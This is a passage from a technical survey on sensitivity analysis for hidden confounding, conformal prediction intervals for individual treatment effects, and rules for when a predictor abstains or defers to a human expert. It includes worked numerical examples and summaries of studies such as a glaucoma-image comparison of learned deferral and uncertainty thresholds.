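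After this correction, the remaining bias is roughly the error in the propensity times the error in ρ⁺, plus the squared error in the quantile that marks off the top outcomes. Errors of 0.1 in each would contribute about 0.01. In simulations with 100 to 12,800 cases, the B-Learner performed almost as well as a version that used the true propensities and quantiles once there were a few hundred cases. The plug-in version did worse at every sample size. The B-Learner was about as accurate as earlier methods when it used the same kind of network or kernel model. It did better with a random forest in the second stage, which earlier methods did not allow.

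Oprescu and colleagues also applied it to a survey of 9,915 Americans, to estimate how eligibility for a 401(k), an employer's retirement savings plan, affects wealth. Analysts who assume no hidden confounding usually find a strong positive effect. At Γ ≈ 1.2, the lower bound on the effect was still positive for most people, but at Γ ≈ 1.8 it was negative for about half. How secure the finding is for a typical person therefore depends on whether an unrecorded trait, such as a taste for saving, could nearly double the odds of having an eligible job.

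### Nobody can learn Γ from the records

The main objection to this method is that the analyst has to supply Γ. The records are equally compatible with Γ = 1 and Γ = 10, and collecting more of them would not help. The method arguably replaces an untestable assumption of no confounding with an untestable number. Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) add, in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, that even when Γ is right, data cannot show where in the range the effect lies. The midpoint of 0.075 to 0.475 is no more likely than the ends unless a prior favors it.

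Γ is also a crude summary because it describes the worst case over all patients. If 1% of them have an unrecorded allergy that almost rules out treatment, Γ is enormous, although those patients can barely affect the average. *Sensitivity analysis under the $f$-sensitivity models* (2022) addresses this by limiting the average strength of confounding instead of the maximum. Γ also restricts only how hidden factors relate to treatment. A factor that strongly affects treatment but hardly affects the outcome causes little bias, yet the bounds are as wide as if it affected the outcome as much as possible. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) identifies the same problem in an older model by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum and adds a separate measure of how hidden factors relate to outcomes.

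Readers should also check which model a study's Γ comes from. Rosenbaum's model compares two people with the same recorded features, while the marginal model compares one person with the average for people with those features. According to *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022), a limit of 2 in the marginal model can correspond to a limit of up to 4 in Rosenbaum's.

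### Reporting the tipping point

As with the earlier limit Λ, an analyst can avoid choosing Γ by reporting the tipping point, here the smallest Γ at which the range includes zero. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes this as a common strategy. In the worked case, the sharp tipping point is 2.5. A doctor can then consider whether, among patients who look the same in the records, anything seen at the bedside could raise the chance of treatment from 50% to 71%, or lower it to 29%.

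The threshold does not have to be zero. If side effects make treatment worthwhile only if it raises recovery by at least 5 points, the tipping point falls from 2.5 to about 2.2. The tipping point also depends on the method. The simpler bounds would give 2, making the conclusion look more fragile than it is. With limited data, the analyst should use the Γ at which a confidence interval for the bounds reaches the threshold.

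Drawing the whole curve of bounds against Γ used to require a new calculation for every value of Γ. Javurek and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 simulated data sets to output the bounds for many patients and values of Γ in a single pass of about three seconds. On new simulated data, its 90% intervals contained the true upper bound 90.3% of the time and the true lower bound 89.5% of the time. These intervals are for the bounds, so their relevance to the effect depends on how well Γ was chosen. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a much simpler check that needs only a published estimate and its confidence interval.

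A tipping point that seems high can still be falsely reassuring. In the drug example with the symptom unrecorded, the sharp bounds reach zero at about Γ = 2.6. But doctors gave the drug to about 90% of patients with the symptom, compared with 29% of patients overall. The symptom therefore raised the odds of treatment from 0.41 to 9, a factor of 22, which is far above 2.6.

### Comparing with recorded factors

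Recorded factors can suggest a plausible Γ, much as age did earlier for the New York estimate. In benchmarking, the analyst removes one recorded factor, such as a previous heart attack, and measures how much it would have changed the odds of treatment. If otherwise similar patients have a propensity of 0.5 overall, but 0.6 with a previous heart attack and 0.4 without one, the factor changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. The conclusion in the worked case would still hold with a hidden factor of that strength, since the lower bound at Γ = 1.5 is 0.17.

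*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) describes how analysts at the travel company Booking.com did this with a more detailed model. The model has separate settings for how strongly a hidden factor affects treatment, how strongly it affects the outcome, and how closely the two influences are related. The analysts usually started with the worst case for the last setting, then lowered it to the benchmarked value. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) applies benchmarking to survival times and compares the tipping point with the confounding from whole groups of recorded factors.

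However, *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that benchmarks based on recorded factors imply no limit on the actual confounder without a strong extra assumption that it resembles those factors. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) likewise warns against using benchmarks to rule out confounding. If a hospital records the factors its doctors consider most important, hidden ones may well be weaker. But the strongest factor may be missing if the doctors rely on how ill a patient looks and the record doesn't capture that.

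### Comparing with a trial

A randomized trial provides evidence about Γ beyond the records. If the records give an effect of 0.30, as in the worked case, and a large trial of the same kind of patients finds 0.10, then Γ must be at least 1.85, because the sharp bounds exclude 0.10 at any smaller value. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, turn this comparison into a statistical test that allows for sampling error. The smallest Γ that the test does not reject is a lower limit on the true Γ.

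They applied it to the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone therapy both in a trial and through ordinary observation. The observational data suggested that the therapy protects against heart disease and stroke, and the trial indicated the opposite. One reason was an unrecorded factor, the time since each woman had started the therapy. De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared the lower limit on Γ with the tipping point, both for all women and after excluding those who had used the therapy before:

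| Outcome and group | Tipping point | Lower limit on Γ from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, all women | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Heart disease, no previous use | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke, all women | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke, no previous use | 1.017 | 1.052 |

The observational conclusion cannot hold where the lower limit exceeds the tipping point, which happens in every row except heart disease among women with no previous use. Even in that row, a hidden factor that changed the odds of treatment by only 2% would be enough to overturn the conclusion.

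In this comparison, a real difference in how the two populations respond to treatment would look like confounding. The comparison would also miss confounding that cancels out on average, and any confounding among patients the trial did not enrol. The lower limit is loose when the hidden factor has little influence on outcomes.

Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* that, without further assumptions, a trial that agrees with the records can't show that Γ is small. Severe confounding might affect only a very narrow group of patients, such as those within a tiny range of ages and blood pressures. However large the trial is, this group could be so small that the trial would probably include nobody from it. A trial can therefore show that a given Γ is too low, but not that it is high enough.

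The theorem no longer applies if the bias varies smoothly from one kind of patient to the next, which is often a reasonable assumption. Fawkes and colleagues use this assumption and trial data to correct the estimates from the records. But even in a simulation that satisfied the assumption, their 95% intervals contained the true conditional effect only about 79% of the time.

### The cost of choosing badly

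An analyst who has to choose a single Γ should consider whether it is worse to set it too low or too high. Jesson and colleagues simulated a policy that treated a patient only if the whole interval favoured treatment. Its squared error relative to the best policy's results was 0.0399 when Γ was set to 1.6 and the true value was about 4.5, but 0.0038 when Γ was set to 4.5 and the true value was 1.6.

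In that simulation, assuming too little confounding was about ten times as harmful as assuming too much. The result could differ where the default is worse, because a large Γ sends more patients to the default. With Γ = 3, the patient in the worked case goes to the doctor, which helps only if the doctor can judge the case better than the model.

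## Prediction intervals for outcomes never observed

Most of the ranges so far were for group averages. A doctor may know that patients like this one gain 10 points on average and still not know whether this patient will gain or lose, because individual outcomes are noisy. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain one person's outcome, and coverage is the share of people whose outcomes fall within their intervals.

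A confidence interval for an average effect is a poor substitute for a prediction interval for an individual effect. In simulations from *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026), 90% confidence intervals for the conditional average effect contained the individual effect only 22% of the time.

### Ranking the errors

Conformal prediction, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed, turns any model's predictions into prediction intervals. In the most common version, an analyst would:

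1. train the model on part of the data;
2. predict the outcomes of the remaining cases, called calibration cases, and record the size of each error;
3. rank these errors and pick the one at the rank that gives the promised coverage;
4. add that error to the prediction for a new case, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

Suppose there are 19 calibration patients and the target coverage is 90%. If a new patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error is 18/20, or 90%. If the 18th smallest error is 12 percentage points and the model predicts 60% recovery, the interval runs from 48% to 72%. With n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, the rank of the calibration error to use is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With fewer than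 nine cases, the rank needed for a 90% interval is larger than the number of cases, so the interval has to be infinite.

The argument works even for a bad model, whose large errors produce wide intervals. But it requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities.

The 90% coverage is also an average over the calibration samples an analyst might draw. With 19 patients per sample, about 8% of samples produce intervals that cover fewer than 80% of new patients. With 999, coverage is nearly always within 2 or 3 points of the target. Memmesheimer and colleagues suggest that about 1,000 cases are often enough in practice.

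The simple version gives every patient an interval of the same width. Conformalized quantile regression refines this by starting from a model that predicts a low and a high quantile of the outcome for each patient, q_lo(x) and q_hi(x). The error is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of that range, counted as negative if the outcome falls inside. If η is the error at the chosen rank, the interval is [q_lo(x) − η, q_hi(x) + η]. It is wider for patients whose outcomes are harder to predict.

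### Weighting the errors by propensity

Predicting an outcome with treatment requires calibration patients who received the treatment. Doctors chose who received it, so these patients are not a random sample. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) corrects for this by weighting each patient's error by 1/propensity. The method weights the new patient by the same rule and sets their error to infinity because it is unknown. It then picks the smallest η such that errors no larger than η make up at least 90% of the total weight.

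Suppose the 19 calibration patients all have a propensity of 0.5. Each has a weight of 2, for a total of 38, and the result depends on the new patient:

| New patient's propensity | Weight | Share of total weight | Error used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5% | 18th smallest |
| 0.25 | 4 | 9.5% | Largest |
| 0.05 | 20 | 34% | Infinite |

The interval is finite only if the new patient carries at most 10% of the weight, which requires a propensity of about 0.24 or more. An infinite interval doesn't help anyone choose a treatment, but it correctly shows that the data contain too little information about patients with lower propensities.

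A finite interval is weaker evidence that the data are adequate. With 90 calibration patients instead of 19, the patient with a propensity of 0.05 would carry exactly 10% of the weight and get a finite interval, even though none of the 90 resembles that patient. A bad propensity estimate can also make the interval finite. If the propensity model estimated 0.3 instead of 0.05 for this patient, the interval would be finite even with 19 calibration patients.

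In a randomized trial with known propensities, the coverage guarantee holds for any model and any sample size. In observational data, the guarantee is only approximate and requires that there be no hidden confounding. Coverage then approaches the target if either the propensities or the outcome quantiles are accurate. When the weights are scaled to average 1, errors in them lower coverage by at most half their average size, so an average error of 0.1 lowers coverage by at most 5 percentage points.

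Lei and Candès tested the method on simulated data sets of 1,000 cases, with either 10 or 100 features, only two of which affected the average outcome. Their intervals came close to the 95% coverage target in all eight settings. BART's prediction intervals also did well when the noise was the same for everyone, but they covered too few cases when it varied, especially if the features were correlated. Two older methods, causal forests and the X-learner, had low coverage throughout, though their intervals are designed for conditional effects. The test was easier than most real problems because the outcome without treatment was always zero, which left only one outcome to predict.

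Weighted intervals can be very wide if few patients received the treatment. *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference* (Farzaneh, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) uses a second model to generate outcomes under treatment for the many untreated patients. The method estimates how often an interval would miss these synthetic outcomes, then corrects the estimate by comparing synthetic with real outcomes among treated patients. It gave narrower intervals than the standard method in all the paper's tests. Coverage does not depend on the second model's accuracy, but the method adds a safety margin that shrinks only as the number of treated patients grows.

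### From two outcomes to one effect

For a patient already in the study, only one outcome is missing. If a treated patient recovered 75% of their kidney function, and the prediction interval for recovery without treatment is 40% to 65%, the interval for the effect is 10 to 35 percentage points.

For a new patient, neither the outcome with treatment nor the outcome without it has been observed. The simplest way to get an interval for the treatment effect is to compute a 95% interval for each outcome and subtract opposite ends. If the intervals are 50 to 80 with treatment and 40 to 70 without it, the interval for the effect runs from −20 (50 − 70) to +40 (80 − 40). Each outcome falls outside its interval at most 5% of the time, so the effect falls outside the combined interval at most 10% of the time.

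The combined interval is often much wider than necessary. Suppose each outcome varies around its prediction in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The two 95% intervals each extend 19.6 points either side, so the interval for the effect extends 39.2. For 90% coverage, 23.3 would be enough if the two outcomes were independent, and 16.4 if their correlation were 0.5. But, as with the two coins, the correlation can't be estimated from the data. Memmesheimer and colleagues reviewed eleven studies and note that several methods implicitly assume independence. In one of those studies, the method's coverage deteriorated when that assumption was false.

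Lei and Candès also propose a nested method. It splits the study in two and uses the first half to build an interval for the missing outcome of each patient in the second half. This gives each of those patients an interval for their treatment effect, and another model learns to predict these intervals from the features. A final conformal step guarantees coverage for new patients. Leaving it out gives much shorter intervals, which still reached the target coverage in Lei and Candès's simulations. In Delbianco and Tohmé's tests, however, the shorter intervals covered 87% of individual effects in one simulation and 81% on the infant-health data, below the 90% target.

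Even the shorter intervals may rarely support a decision. Lei and Candès applied them to data based on a trial that encouraged students to believe ability can grow. They found some evidence of positive individual effects only when they lowered the nominal coverage below about 75%, and no evidence of negative effects even at 50%. A system that acted only when a 90% interval excluded zero would have deferred to a human for nearly every student.

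### Calibrating on a stand-in for the effect

Another approach computes a single interval for the effect. Alaa, Ahmad and van der Laan (2023) call their version conformal meta-learners. As Memmesheimer and colleagues explain, it replaces each patient's outcome with a pseudo-outcome, a noisy number whose average is the conditional effect. One common form is

τ̂(x) + (T − e(x)) / (e(x)(1 − e(x))) × (Y − μ̂_T(x)),

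where τ̂ is the predicted effect, e(x) is the propensity and μ̂_T is the predicted outcome under the treatment received. Suppose the model predicts 60% recovery with treatment and 50% without, and the propensity is 0.25. A treated patient who recovers 64% then has a pseudo-outcome of 10 + 4 × 4 = 26. Ordinary conformal prediction on the pseudo-outcomes gives intervals for the pseudo-outcomes of new patients.

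These intervals can also cover real effects because pseudo-outcomes vary more than the effects do. When the model's estimates are correct, the variance of the pseudo-outcome is σ₁²/e + σ₀²/(1 − e), where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes and e is the propensity. Delbianco and Tohmé show that this is at least as large as the variance of the individual effect, however the two outcomes are related. If both standard deviations are 10 and the propensity is 0.1, the pseudo-outcome has a standard deviation of about 33, while the effect's standard deviation can't exceed 20.

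A larger variance alone does not guarantee coverage. Coverage is guaranteed if errors measured against pseudo-outcomes tend to be larger than errors measured against real effects, across the whole distribution. No data can confirm this condition, again because it depends on how the two outcomes are related. Assuming known propensities and no hidden confounding, Alaa and colleagues prove that a weaker condition always holds for the form above and is enough at high coverage levels.

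### How much confounding would explain away one person's effect

Jin, Ren and Candès (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of individual treatment effects*, replace the assumption of no hidden confounding with the limit Γ from the previous section. Each error's correct weight is then known only to within a range, so their method takes the worst case. For each candidate η, it gives errors up to η their smallest possible weights, and gives larger errors and the new patient their largest.

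Consider a treated patient who recovered 75% of their kidney function, when the model predicts 50% without treatment. To find the smallest plausible effect, an analyst needs an upper limit on recovery without treatment. There are 199 untreated calibration patients, everyone has a propensity of 0.5, and an error is the amount by which recovery exceeded the prediction. For 90% coverage, the method uses the error at the first rank k for which k/(200 − k) is at least 9Γ². With some made-up errors, the results are:

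| Γ | Rank of the error used | Error | Effect is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180th | 15 | +10 |
| 2 | 195th | 22 | +3 |
| 3 | 198th | 28 | −3 |

The patient's Γ-value is the smallest Γ at which the interval includes zero. Here it is between 2 and 3. In data on students' mindsets, Jin and colleagues found that 20% of students had a Γ-value above 1.05, 7.2% had one above 2, and a few reached 5.

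If the true Γ is at most 2, the guarantee limits the share of all students who are wrongly classified as benefiting to 10%. It does not imply that at least 90% of the students with a Γ-value above 2 benefited. Only 7.2% of students had a Γ-value above 2, so the guarantee would hold even if none of them benefited.

In simulations with hidden confounding, intervals that ignored the confounding fell short of their target coverage, while those that allowed for the correct Γ exceeded the target. Jin and colleagues also offer a version that guards against an unlucky calibration sample. If Γ is suitable and the propensity estimates are good, the sample drawn will produce intervals that reach the target coverage with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

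### Coverage on average and for each person

The most important limitation of these methods is that they guarantee coverage only on average across people. If 90% of patients are routine cases with 95% coverage and the other 10% are unusual cases with 45% coverage, the average is still 90%. Lei and Candès note that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every kind of patient unless its intervals are too wide to be useful.

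Delbianco and Tohmé measured the problem in simulations with 4,000 cases and 20 features, of which three mattered. They divided people into tenths by each relevant feature, by the true conditional effect and by propensity, and looked for the tenth with the lowest coverage. The target was 90%, and both outcomes were missing:

| Method | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst tenth | Mean width of finite intervals |
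|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and Candès, nested | 87% | 58% | 11.3 |
| Conformal meta-learner | 95% | 62% | 15.7 |
| Two unweighted intervals, subtracted | 98% | 87% | 18.6 |
| Localized | 99% | 98% | 18.2 |

The paper's own localized method weights each calibration error by how similar that patient is to the new one, giving more importance to features that help a causal forest predict effects. For 90% coverage, the weights must add up to at least nine, where a patient identical to the new one has a weight of one. Otherwise the interval is infinite. Coverage for the new patient is at least 90% minus the average difference between the similar patients' error distributions and the patient's own. The method therefore has to assume that errors change gradually from one kind of patient to the next, in addition to overlap and no hidden confounding, but it doesn't need a propensity model.

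The localized method is probably less reliable than the table suggests. Subtracting two intervals already gives a cautious result, and 4.7% of the method's intervals were infinite, which always count as covering. When one outcome was known and only the other needed an interval, the localized method's coverage in the worst tenth was 71%, compared with 65% for Lei and Candès's method and 35% for unweighted intervals. Localization also helps little on small data sets. The infant-health data had only about 70 treated calibration cases, so the method had to use such broad neighbourhoods that its results were nearly the same as without localization.

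Average coverage also no longer holds when a system selects cases using the intervals themselves. Suppose half of patients get narrow intervals with 82% coverage and half get wide ones with 98%. The average is 90%, but a system that acts only on narrow intervals gets 82%. Coverage can be even lower among intervals selected because they exclude zero. If a treatment has no effect on any of 1,000 patients, about 100 of their 90% intervals will exclude zero, and all of those will be wrong.

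When patients are selected by interval width, the analyst can restore the stated coverage among them by fixing the selection rule before looking at the calibration outcomes and calibrating only on cases that pass it. The rule might, for example, select patients whose predicted quantiles are less than 20 points apart. This leaves fewer cases for calibration.

### When outcomes change as well as patients

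When both the mix of patients and the way outcomes arise have changed, Ai and Ren (2025) handle the two changes separately in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*. They use the new patients' features to estimate the change in the mix, and reweight the errors to match. For the change in outcomes, they assume a limit ρ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the average difference between two distributions, and choose a higher quantile of the weighted errors.

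With ρ = 0.01, a 90% interval uses the 93.7th percentile of the errors instead of the 90th. This allows for the share of patients with errors above that percentile value to rise from 6.3% in the original group to 10% in the new one. With ρ = 0.04, the interval uses the 96.4th percentile.

In simulations with a true ρ of 0.01, ordinary conformal intervals and intervals that corrected only for the mix of patients had less than 90% coverage. An older method that allows for the worst case of both changes together often gave infinite intervals. Ai and Ren's intervals had almost exactly 90% coverage when they used the correct ρ. The results were similar when they trained an income classifier on people in New York and tested it on people in South Dakota.

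The user has to supply ρ or estimate it from outcomes in the new population. As with Γ, records from the old population can't show whether the choice is right. The same calculation can allow for hidden confounding, with ρ limiting its average strength instead of its maximum strength.

Repeated decisions about the same person violate exchangeability in a different way, because today's response depends on earlier ones. Bose and Dempsey (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework*, study phone apps that repeatedly randomize whether to send a health prompt. They prove a lower limit on coverage that falls as the data depart further from exchangeability. Their method assumes known propensities, which such trials provide.

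### Using the outcome that did happen

A review board looking at a past case knows how the patient actually fared, and none of the intervals for the missing outcome has used that as evidence about it. Bodik (2026), in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*, adds this information by assuming a correlation r between a person's two outcomes, among people with the same features. For an untreated patient with outcome y, the predicted outcome with treatment is

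μ̂₁(x) + r λ(x) (y − μ̂₀(x)),

where μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are the usual predictions and λ(x) adjusts for any difference in spread between the two outcomes. The interval shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r²).

Suppose the model predicts 50% recovery without treatment and 60% with it, each give or take 20 points, and λ = 1. The patient went untreated and recovered 70%:

| Assumed r | Predicted recovery with treatment | Interval | Predicted effect |
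|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% to 80% | −10 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 53% to 87% | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 80% exactly | +10 |

Whether treatment would have helped this patient depends entirely on r, which the data can't identify. The strongest assumption gives the narrowest interval, so the interval's width is a poor measure of how much anyone knows. The method also assumes no hidden confounding and a particular form for the joint distribution of the two outcomes. Bodik has a version that widens the intervals to allow for error in the estimated predictions.

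Bodik argues that r is usually positive, because unrecorded traits such as general health affect both outcomes. He cites evidence from more than 30 real data sets in which r was always positive and typically above 0.5. This evidence must rely on stand-ins, such as twins, or on further assumptions.

A rough guess at the correlation r may still be better than ignoring the known outcome. In a simulation with a single feature and a true r of 0.5, the mean squared error was 1.63 with the correct r and 1.80 when the assumed r was off by up to 0.5. The best of four other methods had an error of 2.54. But a wrong guess leaves some error that more data can't remove, so Bodik recommends repeating the calculation over a range of plausible correlations. For the patient above, any range with values on both sides of 0.5 would leave the direction of the effect unsettled.

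## When a predictor should abstain

Intervals and bounds describe how uncertain a prediction is, but someone still has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. Most of the evidence on that decision comes from ordinary prediction, where the right answer eventually becomes known and researchers can count the errors. In glaucoma diagnosis, for example, whether the eye has the disease doesn't depend on what the doctor decides to do.

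### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the model's preferred answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

1 − p > c.

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. With two possible answers and c = 0.2, the model should answer "ill" if the probability of disease is above 0.8, answer "healthy" if it is below 0.2, and abstain in between. If c is 0.5 or more, the model should never abstain, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

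*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not need exact probabilities. If c = 0.2, the model should answer whether the probability of disease is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8. The model only has to place each case on the correct side of the cutoff. A model that gives a probability of 0.9 to answers that are right only 75% of the time will answer when it should abstain, because its stated error of 0.10 is below 0.2 but its actual error is 0.25.

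The cutoffs change if some errors are worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 10 for missing a disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for abstaining. If the probability of disease is q, the expected penalty is 10q for answering "healthy" and 1 − q for answering "ill". Abstaining has a lower expected penalty than either answer when q is between 0.02 and 0.8. The model should therefore answer "healthy" only if the probability that the patient is healthy is at least 98%, and "ill" only if the probability of disease is at least 80%.

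### When the human can also be wrong

When a model abstains, a person usually decides instead, and that person can also be wrong. The expected loss from deferring is therefore the person's chance of error plus a penalty for asking them. Suppose the model has a 0.15 chance of error, a doctor has a 0.10 chance, and the penalty for asking is 0.02. The expected loss from deferring is 0.12, which is less than 0.15, so the model should defer. If the doctor's time were scarcer and the penalty were 0.06, the total would be 0.16 and the model should answer.

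These chances have to be for the case at hand, since averages over all cases can mislead. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost c(x) that varies from case to case, which covers this situation. Here are some invented scans, with a cost of asking of 0.02:

| Scan | Model's error | Doctor's error | Cost of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Model answers |
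| Faint early signs | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | Defer |
| Badly blurred | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 | Model answers |
| Unusual, but familiar to the doctor | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Defer |

A system that looked only at its own uncertainty would pass on the blurred scan first, although the doctor does worse on it. It would pass on the unusual scan only after the one with faint signs, although the doctor helps most there. (The best response to the blurred scan is probably to take another one.)

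### Error against the share of cases answered

Often nobody can assign a value to c, but the analyst can show how the system would perform at each possible threshold. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe the usual method in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. The system answers when its confidence is at least τ. The analyst varies τ and plots the accuracy of the answers against the share of cases answered. Papers on this subject call that share "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of an interval.

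Suppose a model's results on 1,000 cases look like this:

| Model's confidence | Cases | Errors | Error in this band | Error if the system answers this band and those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 95% | 400 | 8 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 90% to 95% | 200 | 14 | 7% | 3.7% |
| 80% to 90% | 200 | 30 | 15% | 6.5% |
| 60% to 80% | 120 | 36 | 30% | 9.6% |
| Under 60% | 80 | 36 | 45% | 12.4% |

The last column gives the curve. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the error rate on answered cases would stay at 12.4% however few the system answered. With a perfect ranking by confidence, the error rate would reach zero once the system abstained on 12.4% of all cases.

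With c = 0.2, answering the top three bands is best. The total loss is 52 errors plus 0.2 for each of the 200 cases withheld, or 92, compared with 124 for answering everything and 102 for answering only the top two bands. The choice depends on the 30% error rate in the next band down, not the 6.5% average among the cases already answered.

Any system can reach a low error by answering almost nothing. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore evaluates the share of cases answered only together with the error on those cases, and does not count a low share by itself as a failure.

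### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A hospital may want an assurance that at most 5% of the system's answers are wrong. In the table, a threshold of 90% confidence seems to satisfy this, with an error of 3.7%, but the true rate could be higher. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv published a method for guaranteeing the error rate in 2017. A simple procedure with such a guarantee is to:

1. choose a list of thresholds in advance, and collect new cases with known answers;
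2. start with the strictest threshold and calculate a 95% upper confidence limit for the error among the cases answered;
3. move to the next threshold if the limit is below the target, and otherwise stop and use the last threshold that passed.

If the 1,000 cases are the new sample, the system makes 8 errors in 400 answers at the 95% confidence threshold. The upper limit on its error rate is 3.6%, so this threshold passes. At the 90% threshold, the system makes 22 errors in 600 answers. The upper limit is 5.2%, so this threshold fails, and the system may answer only 40% of cases. With twice as many cases and the same error rates, the upper limit at the 90% threshold would have been 4.7%, and the threshold would have passed.

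The procedure has at most a 5% chance of selecting a threshold whose true error exceeds 5%. To select one, it would have to accept the first such threshold it tests, and the confidence limit keeps the chance of that to at most 5%. As with conformal intervals, the guarantee requires new cases to come from the same population as the sample, and it applies to the average error over all the answers.

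### Learning when to defer

An uncertainty threshold doesn't account for what the human is good at. Learned deferral, which David Madras and his colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a system to hand over the cases where the expert is more likely to be right than the model. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) credits Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag with the first training loss that leads to the correct rule if the data are plentiful and the model is flexible enough.

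In Mozannar and Sontag's method, the network gets an extra output that stands for deferring. All the outputs s are positive and add up to 1. For a training case with correct answer y, the loss is

−log s(y) − b log s(defer),

where b is 1 if the expert got this case right and 0 otherwise. Suppose that among similar patients the probability of disease is q and the expert is right with probability h. The average loss is then smallest when the outputs for "ill", "healthy" and "defer" are q, 1 − q and h, each divided by 1 + h. The output for deferring is the largest exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model. If q = 0.85 and h = 0.90, the outputs are 0.45, 0.08 and 0.47, so the system defers. Subtracting the cost of asking from h gives the rule from the table of scans.

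The method needs a record of what the expert decided on many cases with known answers. If the expert leaves or improves, the hospital has to collect new decisions and retrain. A threshold on uncertainty needs no such record, and staff can change it at any time.

### A comparison on eye images

Wundram and Baumgartner suspected that uncertainty would also be the more robust guide when images differ from the training data. They compared two learned methods with five uncertainty methods at detecting glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They had 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and used 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing.

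All seven methods used the same type of image network. One learned method trains the network to classify and defer at the same time. The other first trains an ensemble, then trains a small second network that uses the ensemble's predictions and uncertainty to decide whether to defer. The simplest uncertainty method defers when the network's own class probabilities are close to 50%. The others measure disagreement among ten versions of the network. The versions come from an ensemble, dropout, a Bayesian network, or SWAG, which fits a bell curve to the network's weights from late in training.

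Both learned methods in this experiment used a fixed penalty for deferring and had no record of any expert's decisions. If a constant β replaces b in the loss above, as it does in the two-network method, the ideal system only applies a confidence threshold, deferring whenever the model's confidence is below β. The experiment therefore tests whether training a system to defer works better than setting a threshold, and provides little evidence about the advantage of knowing where an expert does well.

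Wundram and Baumgartner scored each method on the images it did not defer. A model that called every eye healthy would be right 97% of the time, so they used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on eyes with glaucoma and the accuracy on eyes without it. If a method defers the right images, this score should rise as the method defers more. They trained ten versions of each learned method with different penalties, and tried 200 thresholds for each uncertainty method.

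Both learned methods helped at low deferral rates, but one stopped helping at about 15% deferral and the other at about 40%. Small changes in the cost setting caused large changes in the deferral rate, so it was hard to obtain a particular rate. The two-network method deferred mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Sending suspected glaucoma to a doctor is sensible in a screening programme, but it doesn't catch the cases that the system wrongly classifies as healthy.

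Among the uncertainty methods, class probabilities, the Bayesian network and SWAG improved steadily as they deferred more, while dropout got steadily worse. Most of the uncertainty methods' scores were close to zero, so a slight change of threshold could make the system defer everything. For the Bayesian network, the useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

The team then corrupted the test images with noise or blur. Blur barely affected most methods. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more, while the two-network method consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly.

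Finally, they tried photographs from a camera that had supplied none of the training images. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random eye with glaucoma above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing), and the share of glaucoma cases found, both without any deferral:

| Method | AUC, original data | Glaucoma found | AUC, new camera | Glaucoma found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
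| Class probabilities | 0.81 | 53% | 0.41 | 4% |
| Ensemble | 0.85 | 49% | 0.53 | 4% |
| SWAG | 0.84 | 71% | 0.58 | 71% |
| Bayesian network | 0.80 | 39% | 0.61 | 17% |
| Dropout | 0.83 | 65% | 0.58 | 29% |
| Learned, one network | 0.84 | 64% | 0.57 | 58% |
| Learned, two networks | 0.82 | 44% | 0.57 | 0% |

SWAG still detected 71% of the glaucoma cases, but only by classifying 79% of the healthy eyes as diseased. No model classified the new images acceptably, so Wundram and Baumgartner did not assess deferral on them. A reliable method would have deferred nearly every image from that camera, and it would be useful to know whether any of the methods would have done so.

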